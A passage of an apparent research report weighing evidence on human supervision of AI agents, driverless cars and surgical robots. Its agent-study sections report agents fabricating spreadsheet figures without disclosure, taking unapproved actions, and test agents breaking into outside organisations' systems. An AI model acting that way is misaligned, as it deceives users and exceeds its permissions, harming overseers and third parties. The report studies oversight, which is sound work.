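People chose from a fixed set of answers in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, so the gain in those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

The results for AIs that were stronger than the person are the most relevant to whether to remove a supervisor, because they use the AI working alone as the baseline. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to prior approval. On average, this made a stronger AI's results worse.

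One team in the meta-analysis ran the same experiment on different tasks, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

These figures imply minimum detection and wrong-override rates. With the hotel reviews, the AI alone would make 27 errors in 100 cases, and people working with it made 31. They must have wrongly overridden at least four of its 73 correct answers, or about 5.5%, and more if they corrected any of its errors. With the birds, errors fell from 27 to 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, a detection rate of at least 63%. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference came from how well people judged its answers.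 Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

An AI that is wrong in 27 of 100 cases isn't reliable. Its errors are common enough for people to expect them, so these two examples don't show how many errors people would catch if the AI erred once in 1,000 cases. The meta-analysis also measured average performance, which doesn't show whether people caught the errors that would do the most harm.

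Choosing the better of two measured results as the baseline also makes it slightly too hard to beat, because that result may be partly luck. This probably explains only a small part of the 0.54 gap. A more practical limit is that the experiments included doctors, students and paid online workers, so the average may be a poor guide to how a radiologist, with far more expertise and more to lose, would perform.

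Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The result does not seem to be limited to older, simpler AI.

AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the 1,955 comparisons could be wrong. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's own results.

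### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Driving offers much more data on machines that work without a supervisor. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries.

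These are the company's own figures, but other analyses have found results in the same direction. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, summarises several of them, including peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues and a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims.

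| Analysis of Waymo | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes, 80% lower rate with any reported injury |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
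| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | Not given by Jang | 68% lower rate of crashes serious enough to report to police |
| Waymo, September 2026 | Over 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury |

The percentages differ partly because the analyses count different things. The driverless cars do better in all of them, and the gap is large enough that it would probably remain after substantial corrections.

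Comparisons between Waymo's crash rates and those of human drivers need some correction. Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo tries to allow for this by using human crash rates for surface streets, which exclude motorways. But the human rates also include drunk or exhausted drivers and old cars with worn brakes, so a lower crash rate than human drivers overall does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober professional in a new car.

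The comparison can be biased either way. Companies must report crashes of driverless cars to the federal regulator even when the damage is far too small to involve the police, while human drivers never report many of theirs. Without adjustment, this makes driverless cars look worse. But Jang found that 52% of crashes involving driverless cars happened with no passenger inside. An empty car has no occupant to injure, so some of the reduction in injuries may not come from better driving.

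Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers in how often crashes caused injury. Among crashes that met a minimum standard of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars affect comparisons of injuries more than comparisons of all crashes serious enough to report, such as the one by Teoh and colleagues.

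A tow is weaker evidence of a severe crash for an automated car than for an ordinary one, because companies tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself even if it has little damage. In Jang's data, the automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159.

Jang also compared how often driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles with how often they were rear-ended. Across all human drivers, the two are equally common in crashes with each other, since each crash has one driver who strikes and one who is struck. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. This suggests that they seldom run into the car in front. Sudden braking could also lower the ratio by causing other drivers to hit them, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars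 were moving.

Some companies' reports of "driverless" crashes list a remote operator, who may have been steering the car. Jang counted 456 crashes with no operator of any kind, all but one of them Waymo's. Including those with a remote operator raised the total to 576. A car that needs remote staff to finish a trip isn't fully autonomous, although they supervise it much less closely than a driver watching the road.

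All these studies compare driverless cars with people driving, so they leave open whether a good supervisor would make the cars safer still.

Waymo's figures show how dull the supervisor's job would be. Waymo equates its 82% reduction in injury crashes to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles. A supervisor who rode 30,000 miles a year would see one about every 49 years. She would see minor crashes and near misses more often, but Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is a serious problem for a job like that.

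### Cars with a person watching

Partial automation (SAE Level 2) leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, while others did not. Researchers also disagree on whether the driver's mental workload changes.

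Insurance claims provide an indirect comparison. The study of 25.3 million Waymo miles also compared the taxis with recent cars that had modern driver assistance. The taxis had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, nearly as large a difference as with drivers in general. Together, the two comparisons imply that the recent cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car.

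Even that modest advantage can't be attributed to partial automation, because recent cars also have automatic emergency braking, newer tyres and different owners, and many may not steer themselves at all. But the comparison suggests that new cars don't fully explain Waymo's advantage.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) comes closest to comparing supervised and unsupervised automated cars. It compares crashes per million miles in San Francisco, excluding freeways. Automated cars with a supervisor crashed about as often as Uber drivers, while Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often and Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often.

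The supervised cars were tested mostly in 2021 and 2022, and the driverless ones came later. Companies remove the supervisor once they think the software is good enough, so driverless cars tend to have better software. The comparison therefore doesn't show that supervisors made the cars worse. The contrast between Waymo and Cruise also suggests that the quality of the system can matter more than whether anyone is in the driver's seat. Chen and Shladover say the samples are too small to show whether automated cars are safer than human drivers.

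Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars. The company reported 14 crashes to the regulator in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi AI System Involved in Multiple Low-Speed Crashes* (2026) includes a fifteenth, in which a car hit a fixed object at 9 mph. Most seem to have been minor. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports two that caused minor injuries.

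Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January. They had 14 crashes, or one every 57,000 miles, but with so few crashes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 34,000 miles to one in 105,000. Tesla estimates that an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Fortune also uses a figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, which would mean the robotaxis crash more than eight times as often as people. The true ratio is probably lower, because the robotaxi count includes bumps that an ordinary driver might never report.

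These crashes are poor evidence against supervision, because the monitors may have prevented many others or almost none. Electrek, which covers electric vehicles, notes that a monitor had a finger on a kill switch, but that nobody outside the company has data on how often the monitors prevented a crash.

### Ways to make supervisors catch more

Much of the advice on improving supervision doesn't include measurements of its effect on error detection. Bainbridge recommends alarms for rare events that someone must notice quickly, and machines that fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. She also recommends giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice in a simulator. Such practice should help them take over but may do little to help them notice when they need to.

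AI developers often add explanations or confidence ratings to help people judge the output. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved on people working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation. This suggests that explanations can make AI assistance more useful, but it doesn't show that they help a supervisor improve on the AI.

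Having the person and the AI handle different parts of a task looks more promising, although the person is then no longer just a supervisor. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work this way did better than other combinations, relative both to people alone and to the better of the person or the AI alone. The studies differed in other ways too, so the division may not be the cause. The 2024 analysis had only four such comparisons, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

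Cars can use a camera to detect when a driver looks away from the road and warn her. But a driver can face the road while thinking about something else, much as Bainbridge's operators could copy down numbers without taking them in. To measure how much a camera helps, researchers would have to count how many of the car's errors drivers correct with and without it, as well as how often they look away.

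Planting errors measures how often a supervisor catches mistakes, and it might also make her more attentive. Suppose she reviews 1,000 cases a week and the machine gets one wrong. Adding 20 planted errors raises the share of wrong cases from 0.1% to about 2%, which gives her more reason to pay attention. If she catches 12 of the 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If she catches 120 of 200 over ten weeks, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%.

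Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors might therefore raise both the detection rate and the wrong-override rate in the break-even condition. Telling the reviewer about each planted error soon afterwards could reduce this problem, because she would know how rarely the machine itself fails. Her employer should also check how many correct cases she changes.

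A supervisor can also record her own answer before she sees the machine's, so that its answer can't influence hers. The benefit depends heavily on what happens when they disagree. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree on 260, including 80 of the machine's 100 errors, but the machine is right in the other 180. If the person's answer always prevails, errors double from 100 to 200.

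If a colleague who is right 85% of the time settles the disagreements, errors fall to 59. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, the same procedure would raise errors from 10 to about 33, unless the colleague learned to side with the machine much more often. Independent judgement is therefore most useful for choosing which cases to review more closely, and that review has to become more accurate as the machine does.

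Checking a machine's work also takes time. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### A study that could settle the matter

Robotaxis would be a good place to test supervision, because driverless cars already carry passengers legally. A company could randomly assign each shift in one fleet to run with or without a trained monitor in the car, keeping the software, roads and remote staff the same. Investigators who didn't know which shifts had a monitor would count the severe crashes.

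They should also record every intervention and simulate what the car would have done without it. This would show which interventions prevented a crash and which were unnecessary, although a simulation can be wrong about how other drivers would have reacted. Any crash that a monitor caused, for instance by braking sharply in front of a lorry, would count against supervision.

If the unsupervised cars have one injury crash every 1.5 million miles and monitors would prevent half of those crashes, the trial would need about 70 million miles in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each monitor covers 30,000 miles a year, the supervised group would need more than 2,300 years of monitors' work. Serious injuries are rarer, so a trial that counted only those would need to be larger still.

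Software that reads medical scans would be cheaper to study because it can handle many more cases. If it makes a severe error once in 10,000 scans and a supervisor would prevent half of those errors, a trial comparing supervised and unsupervised software would need roughly 470,000 scans in each group. The unsupervised group would be harder to justify to patients, so researchers might have to begin where a regulator already allows the software to work alone.

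In either setting, the supervisors should have done the job for months before the count begins, because someone in her first week is likely to watch much more closely than someone who hasn't seen a serious error in a year.

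## Evidence from AI agents on open-ended work

Success is harder to measure when an agent plans a holiday or writes a report than in a robotaxi trial, where researchers can count crashes, because the user may not know exactly what she wants before the agent starts. Most tests avoid this problem by using tasks with a known answer. Testini and colleagues found that tests of AI in data science mostly cover jobs with a fixed target, such as predicting a given quantity. Few involve exploring a dataset and proposing uses for it.

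Some experiments run the same agent both alone and with a user. The user usually does more than supervise, supplying information and doing some of the work as well as catching mistakes. The experiments also measure different things: whether the agent finishes, how good the result is, whether it does anything it had no permission to do, and how much of the user's time it takes. The same agent can do better with a user than alone on one measure and worse on another.

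### How often agents finish

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that works inside a person's web browser. The agent highlights the button it is about to click, explains why, and goes ahead after five seconds unless the person objects. This is close to Level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The person can also pause the agent, take a few steps, and hand back control. In one task, the agent couldn't find a forum about space. The person opened the forum, and the agent then found the right post by itself.

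The test used 27 tasks on shopping, social and technical websites, and two AI models.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Person's steps per task | Agent's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.48 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 1.14 | 6.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.15 | 4.77 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.93 | 0 |

A little human help nearly doubled the success rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than today's best. People working with GPT-4o also completed more tasks than people working alone, but with only 27 tasks, that six-point lead could easily be due to chance. Llama, a much smaller model, completed almost no tasks alone. People working with it did worse than people working alone, though they took fewer than half as many steps.

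The users were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system well and had an interest in its success. They also helped judge the results, because the agent marks each task as a success or failure and the user can overrule it.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system that can ask its user for help when it gets stuck. The developers ran it on GPT-4o and tested it on 162 questions that may require web searches, files and code, with another AI model playing the user. Answering one question in this style means finding the number a botanical database assigns to a group of fungi, then working out what its check digit would be if it were an ISBN.

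Working alone, the agent answered 30.3% of the questions correctly. With a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, it answered 42.6% correctly and asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks. With a simulated user that had a written plan for solving each question, it answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

The hints may not explain all of the improvement, because the simulated user also answered for the agent when the agent produced no final answer. With the written plans, this happened in 18% of tasks, so it could account for as many as 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. The gain from the stronger model is also less impressive than it seems. When the developers ran the whole system on that model with no user, it scored 42.5% on a separate set of questions from the same test, about the same as GPT-4o with the stronger model's help.

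*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 397 tasks, ranging from airline bookings to coding and research proposals. The models worked alone and then as equal partners with a simulated user. Averaged across the models and six kinds of task, working with the simulated user raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points.

The effect of adding a user varied widely. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 13.3% to 66.7% on research tasks but fell from 16.1% to 9.7% on airline tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely involved the user, and it failed every research task with or without one. Llama 3.1 8B hardly benefited, probably because it couldn't carry out the user's suggestions.

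The published percentages also imply that some results got worse with the user involved. GPT-4.1 alone solved 90 of the 397 tasks. With the user, it solved 73 (24%) of the 307 tasks it had failed alone, but failed 22 (24%) of the 90 it had solved.

These two rates correspond to the detection rate and the wrong-override rate in the break-even condition, applied to whole tasks instead of single actions. When they are equal, a user helps only if the agent fails more than half the time. GPT-4.1 failed 77% of the time, so working with a user helped. If an agent failed on 10% of tasks and the same rates applied, working with the user would raise its failure rate to about 30%.

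The rates might not stay the same, because a better agent might also make better use of what the user told it. The user also isn't responsible for every change, since an agent may succeed at a task on one try and fail on another.

### When the agent has all the instructions

Much of a user's value may come from supplying information rather than catching errors. In many of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the simulated user knows something the agent doesn't, such as which cabin a passenger wants to fly in. An agent with no user has to guess. The experiment therefore shows that asking users what they want is useful, but it is weaker evidence that someone should watch the agent once it has that information.

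Real users also know things that the agent doesn't. In a small study of *Magentic-UI*, 12 people supervised three tasks at once, including one to compare ticket prices for the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that one participant didn't live in Washington State, and she had to correct it. Participants often edited the agent's plan before it started, usually to add their own preferences.

*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the user's advantage in information by giving agents that worked alone the complete instructions at the start. It tested agents on 101 jobs done by typing commands into a computer, such as analysing data or building software. Agents with a user received the instructions bit by bit from a script, which also corrected them, changed the requirements and set traps, such as asking for sensitive files to be bundled up as if this were a daily habit. The work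 had to pass the same final checks in both cases.

The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results are much more informative about current agents than results from GPT-4o. Across 11 models running in Claude Code, the agents passed 47.4% of the time alone and 46.8% with the user. These averages are almost equal because the user's presence turned failure into success in 17.9% of runs and success into failure in 18.5%.

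Involving a user turned 34% of failures into successes and 39% of successes into failures. At those rates, a user helps only agents that fail more than about 53% of the time, which is almost exactly how often these agents failed.

How much a model gained from the user also depended on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.9 percentage points in Claude Code but lost 9.0 in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.2 points in Claude Code and 9.0 in Codex.

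The design put the agents with a user at a disadvantage, since a real supervisor would not normally withhold instructions or set traps. A time limit of ten hours instead of six partly compensated for this. Liu and colleagues also used newer models than the earlier experiments did, so the lack of a gain could be due to the agents' ability as well as their instructions.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that information explains most of the benefit. In Wu and colleagues' view, the agent knows the goal of their coding and research tasks from the start, but GPT-4.1 still gained 13 percentage points from the user in coding and 53 in research.

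Those gains grew when the user volunteered relevant information instead of waiting for the agent to ask. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. The extra involvement again had mixed effects, fixing eight failed research tasks but causing seven others to fail.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a user can spoil a task by giving new instructions partway through. Agents coped with a series of changed requirements 98.8% of the time, but they kept to earlier constraints only 54.4% of the time. When instructions from different stages conflicted, they handled the conflict properly 29.3% of the time. Some treated a new request as a replacement for the whole goal. This is a serious problem for open-ended work, where the goal develops as the work goes on. If a user asks for a new chart in a report, for example, the agent might ignore the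 word limit she set an hour earlier.

### The quality of finished work

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) measured quality separately from completion. It used three tasks where the user's preferences or knowledge matter: planning a trip, writing a research paper's review of earlier work, and drawing conclusions from a table of data. The user and the agent could edit a shared document without having to take turns.

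The table gives the results for GPT-4o, with an AI model simulating the user. Quality is scored from 0 to 1 on finished tasks only. The overall score is quality multiplied by the share of tasks finished, so an unfinished task counts as zero.

| Task | Finished: alone / with user | Quality: alone / with user | Overall: alone / with user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 87.3% / 73.5% | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
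| Discussion of earlier work | 96.0% / 97.0% | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.64 |
| Data analysis | 99.1% / 89.1% | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.39 |

Involving the user improved the quality of finished work on all three tasks but made finishing less likely on two of them. Some agents ignored the user's messages or repeated themselves until they ran out of their 30 steps. If an unfinished trip plan is worthless, GPT-4o did slightly better at trip planning without the user. But a user who can start again would probably prefer to be involved.

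Ninety-nine real users worked with agents in 150 sessions, 50 for each type of task, and completed the task every time. They preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone in 86% of the trip plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the discussions of earlier work. The agent working alone had only the opening request, whereas users could explain what they wanted as the joint work progressed. People may also favour a plan they helped to make.

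In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents had done all the engineering on questions from unpublished research. The original researchers rejected both results, although a test that checked only for a working experiment would have counted both as successes.

People who do open-ended work for a living also do things nobody asked for. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks in fields such as data analysis, writing and design. Two of the three workers who designed a company's web page made it suit phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents designed for laptops only.

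The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the workers', and some of their failures were hard to see. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another couldn't read the company reports it had been given, so it searched the web for other copies.

A supervisor would have to compare the spreadsheet with the bills to catch the invented amounts, and people often check less thoroughly than that. In the experiment *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent on programming tasks. Sometimes the agent's work was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a hidden defect. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran general checks that produced no evidence of the defect, and others saw the evidence but misinterpreted it.

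Reading the agent's messages may not help much either. When agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment failed to follow a constraint, the finished product violated it in 91.3% of cases. Among the violations where the researchers could also assess the conversation, the agent had communicated properly in 53.3%. In those cases, a supervisor who followed only the conversation would have had little reason to inspect the product.

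### Actions nobody approved

Wu and colleagues included 35 tasks in which certain actions required a person's permission. Having a user present improved all five models' results on these tasks, raising the share with no unauthorised action by an average of 26.9 percentage points, about three times the gain in task completion.

Part of that improvement follows from how safety was defined. The same action counted as safe if a user had approved it but unsafe if an agent working alone, with nobody to ask, took it. The result suggests that agents often asked when they could, but it doesn't show that the actions they took were less harmful.

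An agent can finish a task without respecting the user's authority. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 91.0% of the successful runs with a user failed at least one check on the agent's conduct, such as whether it explained its plans, admitted risks or asked before a dangerous step. In one harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 47.5% of the tasks but scored zero for safety.

A model got credit for a type of situation only if it passed every relevant check in at least 75% of cases, so a score of zero does not mean that it always behaved dangerously. The researchers scored conduct only when a user was present, so there is no comparison with the same agent working alone.

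In 2026, agents under test also reached real systems outside their tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In separate tests with some safeguards switched off, the UK AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few cases, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 4% to 15%.

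None of these tests had a comparison group with a supervisor, so they show that agents sometimes take such actions, but not how many a supervisor would have prevented. Researchers could measure this in a sealed copy of the same environment by having a person approve or refuse the agent's connections in half of the runs. They would also need to count the harmless connections that the person refused.

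In such a trial, the supervised arm could easily be safer but complete fewer tasks. An agent that gets its answer by breaking into another system has still finished the task, so a supervisor who stops it would lower the completion rate.

### The person's time

Counting only the steps a person takes can understate the time supervision requires. People using Huq and colleagues' browser agent took 1.14 steps per task instead of 9.93. But they had up to five seconds to consider each of the agent's 6.36 steps, which could add about half a minute of watching per task. An agent that asked for help only when necessary would save them that time.

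Agents have not reliably requested help when they needed it. *ProSoftArena* (2026) compared two kinds of help for agents using VSCode, a code editor. Letting a person take over whenever they chose raised the weaker agent's success rate on one group of tasks from 6.7% to 66.7%. Providing help only at the agent's request achieved much less, mainly because the agents seldom requested it.

A fixed rule can make an agent ask for help, but the best rule depends on the task. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how many times an agent crafting tools in a game could fail before it had to consult an expert. Allowing more failures reduced the expert's work. When making a wooden sword, the agent still succeeded every time with up to five failures allowed. With a stone pickaxe, which takes more stages to make, success fell sharply once the limit exceeded three. By the time the agent asked for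 help, it could be unable to recover.

Another approach is to predict when the user will want to step in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a version of the browser agent that does this. Users rated their experience with it 36.8% higher than with the original, although the same underlying agent did the browsing. Only four people took part in the comparison, and they did not rate the agent's success.

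Checking the result takes time as well. The workers in Wang and colleagues' study charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two of the agent systems cost $0.94 and $2.39. Suppose a person checks everything an agent produces and redoes the failures herself. Let *s* be the agent's success rate, and let *a* and *c* be the costs of running the agent and checking its work, as shares of what the person would charge to do the job. The total cost is *a* + *c* + (1 − *s*), which is less than 1 only if

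*c* < *s* − *a*

If the agent succeeds half the time and costs a tenth as much as the person, using it saves money only if checking its work takes her less than 40% of the time she would need to do the job herself. This assumes that she notices every failure. If she misses some, the arrangement is cheaper, but some of the work is wrong.

Some workers in the study chose to use AI. Those who used it for particular steps finished 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who had it do the whole task took 17.7% longer, largely because of checking and debugging. The slowdown is weak evidence, because the percentages imply that only about three of the 48 workers handed over the whole task. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers may also have had less expertise.

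The division of work can matter more than the amount of supervision. In one demonstration, an agent failed a data-analysis task because it got stuck trying to find the files. After a person collected them, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than it took a person alone.

Agents now attempt much longer jobs, and many still need help. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, so it doesn't measure how often intervention works. For example, suppose agents succeed at 40 of 100 such tasks, and people intervened in 22 of those successes. The success rate among tasks with intervention would be 81% if people also intervened in five of the 60 failures, but 29% if they intervened in 55.

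Some of the 22 might also have succeeded without help. To find out how many, OpenAI would have to withhold help from a random selection of the agents that seemed to need it.

One person can supervise far more work when a computer can check the results. In July 2026, one engineer supervised about 50 workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. A port should behave like the original, so tests can find many of the mistakes without the engineer's attention. An eight-hour day divided equally among 50 workflows would leave less than ten minutes for each, which may be enough to investigate a failed test but is very little time to decide whether a research report has answered the right question.

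## What carries over from medical robots to open-ended tasks

The engineer who supervised the port of Bun could compare the new program with the old one's behaviour, just as a surgeon supervising a dental robot can compare an implant's position with the planned one. Someone who asks an agent for a research report has no such target fixed in advance. No study has tested whether results from surgical robots predict how well supervised agents perform, so the answer must be inferred from the conditions that make the surgical results meaningful.

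Even within medicine, results don't always carry over. According to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, the predictability that bone robots rely on is insufficient for soft tissue. In *Robot-Assisted Dentistry*, Alghamdi, Alqahtani and colleagues (2026) argue that robots that bend orthodontic wires and implant robots need different standards, noting that researchers judge the former by how consistently they reproduce a shape and the latter by accuracy, complications and safety margins.

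Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, rate the difficulty of the surroundings and of the task separately from autonomy. They rate ROBODOC's hip replacement work at autonomy level 4, where 5 is the highest, but at only 3 out of 5 for both kinds of difficulty. In their view, autonomy cannot increase without more robustness, the ability to cope with circumstances outside the specification. A good record in predictable surroundings is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in unpredictable ones.

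### The conditions behind the surgical results

Surgeons approve the plan before a bone-cutting robot starts. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes a surgeon spending 15 to 20 minutes positioning a virtual implant on a model of the patient's knee. During the cutting, she mainly has to judge whether the robot is following the approved plan. An agent researching a topic changes its plan as it reads, so its supervisor's first approval covers less and less of the work. The supervisor also has to approve important changes, or she will be overseeing work she never agreed to.

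A fixed plan also lets researchers scan the patient afterwards and measure how far the implant is from its intended position. But Alghamdi and colleagues stress that this distance doesn't directly measure whether the robot prevented harm. If the robot's map of the jaw is out of line with the real jaw, it can drill precisely in the wrong place. A robot that resists movement away from the planned path could even hinder a surgeon who tries to correct it. Open-ended tasks without a fixed plan have no equivalent of a figure such as 0.29 mm, because a research agent that departs from its outline may have made a mistake or found a better question.

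The TSolution One works in a small space that the surgical team checks before the robot cuts. The team clamps the leg, pins the bones to a frame attached to the robot, and confirms that the knee is within the cutter's range. The robot can still cause harm within this space. Liow and colleagues note that it cannot distinguish between types of tissue, so the surgeon has to hold tendons out of the way or stop the machine. An agent with internet access, by contrast, can do harm in places its supervisor isn't watching and may not know to check.

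The surgeon can also do the operation herself. *Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty* reports that surgeons switched to the conventional technique in 1% to 22% of robotic operations, depending on the study, and says that anyone using a robot should be fully qualified to operate without it. A user who can't program can supervise a coding agent, but she will probably miss more of its errors than a programmer would. If the agent fails, she can't finish the work herself and may have to go without the program.

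Surgical robots get far more human supervision per machine than most companies could afford for an agent. Liow and colleagues describe a surgeon, an assistant and a nurse working with one robot, plus someone from the manufacturer to control it and deal with technical errors. Even an error-detection rate measured in an operating theatre would be a poor guide to how many errors one person would catch while supervising 50 agents.

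Stopping is usually safe in bone surgery, but it can harm the patient. Liow and colleagues abandoned the robot in 10% of their patients, and up to 3.2% needed early repeat surgery because of technical errors after the robot was abandoned. In one patient, the shinbone part of the implant was too far to the side, and surgeons replaced it after 20 months. The percentages match three patients and one patient out of the 31 in the robotic group of the team's earlier trial. If they come from that trial, one of the three abandoned operations led to another operation, but three cases are too few to estimate a rate. For an AI agent, the danger of stopping depends on what it has already changed. A half-written report can be finished later, but stopping partway through a transfer of customer records may leave both the old and new databases unusable.

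Finally, a surgical robot's failure rate in past patients is some guide to its failure rate in similar patients. Blood or a surgeon's hand can block the camera's view, but these obstructions aren't timed to cause the most damage. An attacker, however, looks for the inputs that make an AI agent fail and then repeats them, so the agent's past failure rate is a poor guide to how often it will fail under attack.

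### Attempts to adapt surgical levels to software

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) adapts the autonomy scales for driving and surgical robots to software that reads X-rays, plans treatment or manages a clinic's work. Shujaat argues that the older scales were not designed for dental clinics, where patients and routines vary and some steps are much easier to reverse than others. Software that plans a series of removable braces can have the same level of autonomy as a robot that cuts bone, but its mistakes are easier to reverse because a dentist can change the next brace.

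The framework rates each function separately and specifies the conditions under which it may operate, including the type of patient and how long staff have to reverse an action. From Level 3, the system carries out tasks itself, with checkpoints before irreversible steps. Shujaat identifies the main risk at this level as "supervisory neglect", when a clinician who could override the system fails to do so. The framework is an untested proposal.

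Zhu and colleagues, who based their three-level scale for medical agents partly on surgical robots, point out that an agent works from images, earlier reports and the output of other programs, and never observes the patient's condition directly. A supervising clinician who sees only the same records may repeat the agent's mistake, but a dentist, for example, can also look in the patient's mouth.

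*From chat to act* describes how such an agent might help when a patient arrives with a suspected inflammation of the arteries. The agent could find the latest blood test, check the patient's record for reasons to avoid steroids, and book an ultrasound scan without asking anyone, but it would need approval for more critical actions. Staff can easily cancel the scan. Checking the record is riskier than it looks, because if the agent misses a reason to avoid steroids, a doctor who relies on the check could prescribe a dangerous drug.

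*Toward Autonomous Clinics* goes furthest in treating software and robots together, with one framework for AI that reasons about patients and machines that touch them. Clinicians define the task and keep authority over exceptions. *The robotic PIANO* is more cautious and says that robots' success at supervised stitching doesn't establish that they can manage a whole operation or a patient. The two papers differ little on supervision practices. They borrow levels, limits and checkpoints from surgery, which assumes much less than claiming that a robot's accuracy or safety record predicts an agent's.

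### Three tasks for an agent

The table rates three agent tasks against the surgical conditions. The ratings are judgements based on the nature of each task, not measurements.

| Condition | Translating a codebase with a full test suite | Writing a research report | Managing an inbox that receives hostile messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approved beforehand | Mostly | The question, but not the route | General rules only |
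| Error measured against the plan | Yes, by the tests | No | For a few clear errors, such as a leaked file |
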